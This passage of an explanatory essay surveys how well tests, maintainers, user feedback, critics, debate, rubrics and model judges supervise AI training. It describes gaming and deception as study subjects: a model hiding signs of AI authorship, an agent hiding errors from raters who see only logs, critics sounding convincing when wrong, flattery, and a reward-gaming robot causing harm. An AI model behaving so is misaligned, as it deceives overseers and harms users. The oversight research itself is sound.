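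The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 points below the test results, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

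The adjustment is probably generous to the agents. In the notation used earlier, dividing approval by $t$ gives the share of good patches $c$ only if the false positive rate $f$ is zero. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, the agent with 34% approval has

$$c = \frac{0.34 - 0.10}{0.68 - 0.10} = 41\%$$

and not 50%. On the other hand, each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the agents could do, and newer models may do better.

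Maintainers rejected some patches for style or project conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the total approval rate hardly rose, but a developer watching the tests would have seen clear progress, because many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for poor code quality.

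A reward for working code alone can also miss security flaws. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, cites a benchmark built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The best of six leading agents wrote code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of its 450 tasks. Some of the insecure programs worked, so such a reward would have given them full marks.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, an independent judge disputed the verdict in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which inherits its tests from the original projects, but in only 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote the checks by hand. Training on inherited tests could therefore penalize a good solution for differing from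 the original.

Maintainers' everyday decisions to accept or reject code are free and plentiful, but they are not gold labels either, because they are made much less carefully than the reviews that METR paid for. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' attempts to tidy up existing code, and that many of the merged changes added new warnings from automatic code checkers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that most of the tests that came with merged fixes also passed on the code before the fix, so those tests gave no evidence that the fixes made anything faster.

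Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Some failed to build or contained a wrong fix, and others broke a project's policy on AI. Sometimes the maintainer said only that the contribution looked machine-written, and in most cases the maintainer gave no reason. A model trained on these decisions might learn to hide signs of AI authorship, which would raise its acceptance rate without improving its code.

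Spangher and colleagues' data on maths and coding show the same mixture of substance and presentation. Stated criteria missed 8% to 26% of predictable preference in maths, depending on the task, and 8% to 28% in coding. For merged pull requests, the best automatic checks were whether failing tests now passed and whether passing tests still did. Among the written criteria, the best were that the description was clear and that the change had a single purpose.

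On Math Stack Exchange, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria such as "no hidden assumptions" reached about 0.65. Askers may still care about errors. If most answers on the site are already correct, correctness can't distinguish the accepted answer from the rest, and programs are poor at checking proofs written in ordinary prose. When the criteria and the full model picked different answers, the full model's pick was accepted 1.4 times as often as the criteria's pick.

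It therefore makes sense to use the automatic check to determine whether an answer is correct, and to have people compare only answers that pass. If two programs pass a good test suite and a maintainer prefers the one with clearer structure, her choice can't reward a bug that the tests would have caught. It can still reward one that they miss, so the arrangement depends on how thorough the suite is. Lanchantin and colleagues showed that mixing the two signals is at least practical by training a model on maths and chat together.

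Tests and maintainers judge code when it is submitted, but some errors come to light only when someone tries to use the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether a model can find such errors without being told about them. The researchers took 500 hard prompts with strong answers and had a model plant one error in each answer, in four different ways. One planted error made a database command delete all accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Another model then revised the answer, with or without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 answers from real conversations in which users had complained.

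| Model revising the answer | Errors | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the fixed answer when only feedback had led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | Planted | 43% or 49% | 78% or 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | From users' complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | From users' complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for Qwen3 8B on planted errors, but both show a gain of more than 30 points. Even a comment that said only that something was wrong helped, raising Gemini's rate from 86.3% to 89.7%.

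The last column matters most for training. The judge, a stronger model called Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions and often failed to pick the only one that fixed the problem. Ties counted as failures, so the 34% doesn't mean that the judge preferred the unfixed answer in all the remaining cases. But across all the planted errors, it preferred the revisions Gemini 3 Flash made without feedback to those made with feedback, by 37.8% to 27.2%. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that user feedback made answers worse.

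The judge chose the original answer over the corrupted copy at least 96% of the time, so it could recognise the errors in principle. It made mistakes when the two revisions also differed in many other ways, and the researchers found that revisions without feedback contained relatively more style changes.

The results from real conversations are less reliable. A model classified whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model on the feedback. Still, the study gives developers a reason to collect specific complaints from users. A complaint that a command deletes every account gives a developer something to check, unlike the thumbs-up clicks that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.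 These complaints need filtering, though, because a model classified only 48% of them as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For instance, a user who wanted the pasta recipe to be vegan hadn't found a mistake.

### When people can judge with help

Pairs of responses that are too hard for raters to judge unaided may become easy once someone shows them where to look. Human annotators in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study could confirm whether a revision had fixed a known error, but found it too hard to compare two long revisions from scratch. Several methods try to give raters this kind of guidance.

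A second model can critique an answer by listing its faults for the rater to consider before deciding. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe them, then trained a critic on people's preferences between critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

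A critic's false reports can lead a rater to reject good work. Suppose she accepts 80% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones, so her evaluability $J$ is 0.30. A critic that lowers these rates to 70% and 25% raises $J$ to 0.45. But if its invented bugs lead her to accept only 50% of correct programs, while she still accepts 25% of wrong ones, $J$ falls to 0.25, which is lower than without the critic. Developers should therefore measure both rates before using critiques to produce training labels. A critic trained on raters' approval can also learn to sound convincing even when it is wrong, so planted bugs are valuable as gold labels for the critic.

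In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either chooses between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent can expose it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues let the debaters, but not the judge, read passages from the QuALITY dataset. The judge could see quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Model judges did so 76% and 48% of the time.

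If a judge's mistakes are random, an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 88% is very valuable for training. $J$ would rise from 0.20 to 0.76 by the formula given earlier for pair labels. The number of labels needed to detect which answers are better would fall by a factor of about 33.

Part of the benefit comes from hearing somebody who has read the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues compared debates between people with arguments from a single expert, whose assigned answer was right half of the time. Judges were correct in 84% of the debates and 74% of the one-sided arguments. Adding an opponent therefore raised accuracy by ten points, much less than the gain over hearing no argument at all.

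The evidence for debate is also weaker outside reading tasks. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges on several kinds of question. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed in maths, coding and other tasks where the judge and debaters saw the same material. These findings suggest that debate helps more when the judge lacks information than when it lacks skill. None of these three studies trained a model on the judges' verdicts and then tested whether its answers had become more correct.

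**Rubrics.** A rubric breaks one vague judgement into several narrower ones. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model studies a code base and writes criteria for a particular task, at a typical cost of about $0.25. A judge model can then score a patch without running it. The judge gave stable scores when it repeated the scoring with the same rubric. On one benchmark, the ranking of 15 coding systems by the rubric scores of their failing patches agreed with their ranking by number of issues solved.

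That agreement is encouraging because it suggests that rubric scores separate near misses from hopeless attempts. But agreement with tests doesn't show that the rubric catches problems the tests miss. Comparing rubric scores with blind reviews by maintainers would be more informative.

People can also apply the same written criteria differently. Spangher and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. Raters may similarly benefit more from discussing difficult examples together than from a longer rubric, although the psychiatrists who trained together for 90 minutes still disagreed a great deal.

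Sometimes raters need better evidence because they have the skill to judge but can't see what matters. For example, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward programs for simulated robots, and two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of the trained robots without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings of whether the robot had done its task correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for simple jobs such as opening a drawer, but at only 0.36 for care tasks such as scratching a patient's itch.

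On video, a robot arm hovering near the right spot looks much like one touching it. One itch-scratching robot scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A force reading beside the video would have made the problem obvious to any rater. Critiques or a longer deadline would have helped much less, because the clip did not show how hard the robot was pressing.

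**Feedback after the outcome.** Raters can also wait to judge an answer until it has been used. In the simulated shop from *RLHS*, training on ratings given after the purchase avoided the harm done by training on first impressions. People who used the resulting adviser still made decisions worth 0.43 on average, when the best possible was 1. Simulated customers also learned the relevant fact soon after the purchase, whereas real customers may learn it months later or never.

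Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that when people judge a half-finished piece of work, they imagine how it will end and compare it with what else could have been done. On this view, a first impression is a forecast. Someone who rates the work in hindsight knows how it ended, but still doesn't know what would have happened otherwise.

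Luck is therefore a new source of error. Suppose one adviser's plans work out for 80% of clients and another's for 60%. If we compare one client of each, the better adviser's client does better 32% of the time, the worse adviser's 12%, and the rest are ties. About 27% of the comparisons that aren't ties therefore favor the worse adviser. Unlike raters' taste for confident answers, this error is random, so more comparisons reduce it. Hidden harm is a more serious problem for ratings made in hindsight. A client whose contract contains a bad clause may stay satisfied for years, and by the time the clause causes trouble, the developer will have replaced the model several times.

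### When nobody can judge in the time available

For some tasks, even experts with good tools can't tell which of two answers is better in time for the next training run. Examples include a ten-year research plan or a log of an agent's actions that is too long for anyone to read. Leaving the decision to people, as Spangher and colleagues suggest for taste that models can't learn, doesn't help if people can't judge either. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for human ratings, but most of the evidence comes from tasks where someone knew the answer.

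One proposal is to divide the work into pieces that people can check. For example, a 300-page contract could be split into 30 ten-page sections, each given to a different rater. The raters can catch a mistake within one section, but they will miss a conflict between a clause on page 4 and another on page 212 unless somebody knows to compare them. Dividing the work helps most when the quality of the whole is close to the sum of the quality of its parts, which is often untrue of the plans and arguments that are hardest to judge.

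Another is to inspect a sample thoroughly. Lang and colleagues' example of the agent that installs software shows how large the sample may have to be. Hiding errors was worth 3.0 to the user but 4.5 to a rater who saw only the log, and showing them was worth 3.5 to both. If developers inspect a share $s$ of the runs fully and average all the ratings together, hiding errors earns

$$3.0\,s + 4.5\,(1-s) = 4.5 - 1.5\,s$$

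This falls below 3.5 only when $s$ is more than two thirds. If they can inspect only 10% of runs, they would have to give each inspected run more than 18 times the weight of an uninspected one. Training on the inspected runs alone removes the incentive to hide errors, but leaves only a tenth of the labels. Inspecting a sample also helps only if a full inspection can reveal the truth.

A different approach is to train a strong model on a weak judge's labels, in the hope that it will learn the intended task instead of copying the judge's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, with an extra loss term that let GPT-4 stay confident when it disagreed with the labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The approach worked much less well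 for reward models that predict people's preferences, the most relevant case here. A small model's errors may also differ from those people make when judging superhuman work.

The most common substitute for human ratings is a model judge, which can read more than a person in the same time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test of one. Claude Opus 5 and two human raters rated how well the simulated robots had done their tasks, and the researchers compared these ratings with the benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 1. The human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the robot had done badly, moderately or well. The model's ratings were as close as the human ones on poor performances and slightly closer on moderate ones, but on good performances they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average.

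The judge was thus least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones. If this holds more widely, a model judge will be most useful early in training and give a weaker signal as the policy improves, which could limit further progress. It would also be a reason to be cautious about judging other models by their performance on easy cases.

The conclusion is limited because the study covers only robot control, both human raters were among the researchers, and the comparison treats the benchmark score as the truth even though it could be exploited. In two tasks that called for walking and crawling, nine trained robots earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters found all nine robots' movements unnatural. Some of the judge's disagreement with high scores may therefore have been justified, although the human raters saw the same flaws and still stayed much closer to the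 benchmark.

A judge with this weakness can still guide a search to good results. When a search for reward programs relied only on the model's ratings, it came second of eight methods across 21 tasks. The top method used the same procedure but ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward.

People also had to correct the judge's inputs. The judge had scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and nobody noticed until a person watched them. Checking only the ratings that a rater is unsure about may not catch such problems. Human ratings given with low confidence were no further from the benchmark than those given with medium confidence, though the sample was too small to be sure.

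A fairer test would use work that takes experts weeks to verify. Some models would train on quick human ratings, and others on ratings made with help from critiques, debates or a model judge. The experts' verdicts, kept out of the training data, would show which kind of help produces real gains. This experiment would be slow and expensive, but it will be needed more as models take on work that fewer people can check.
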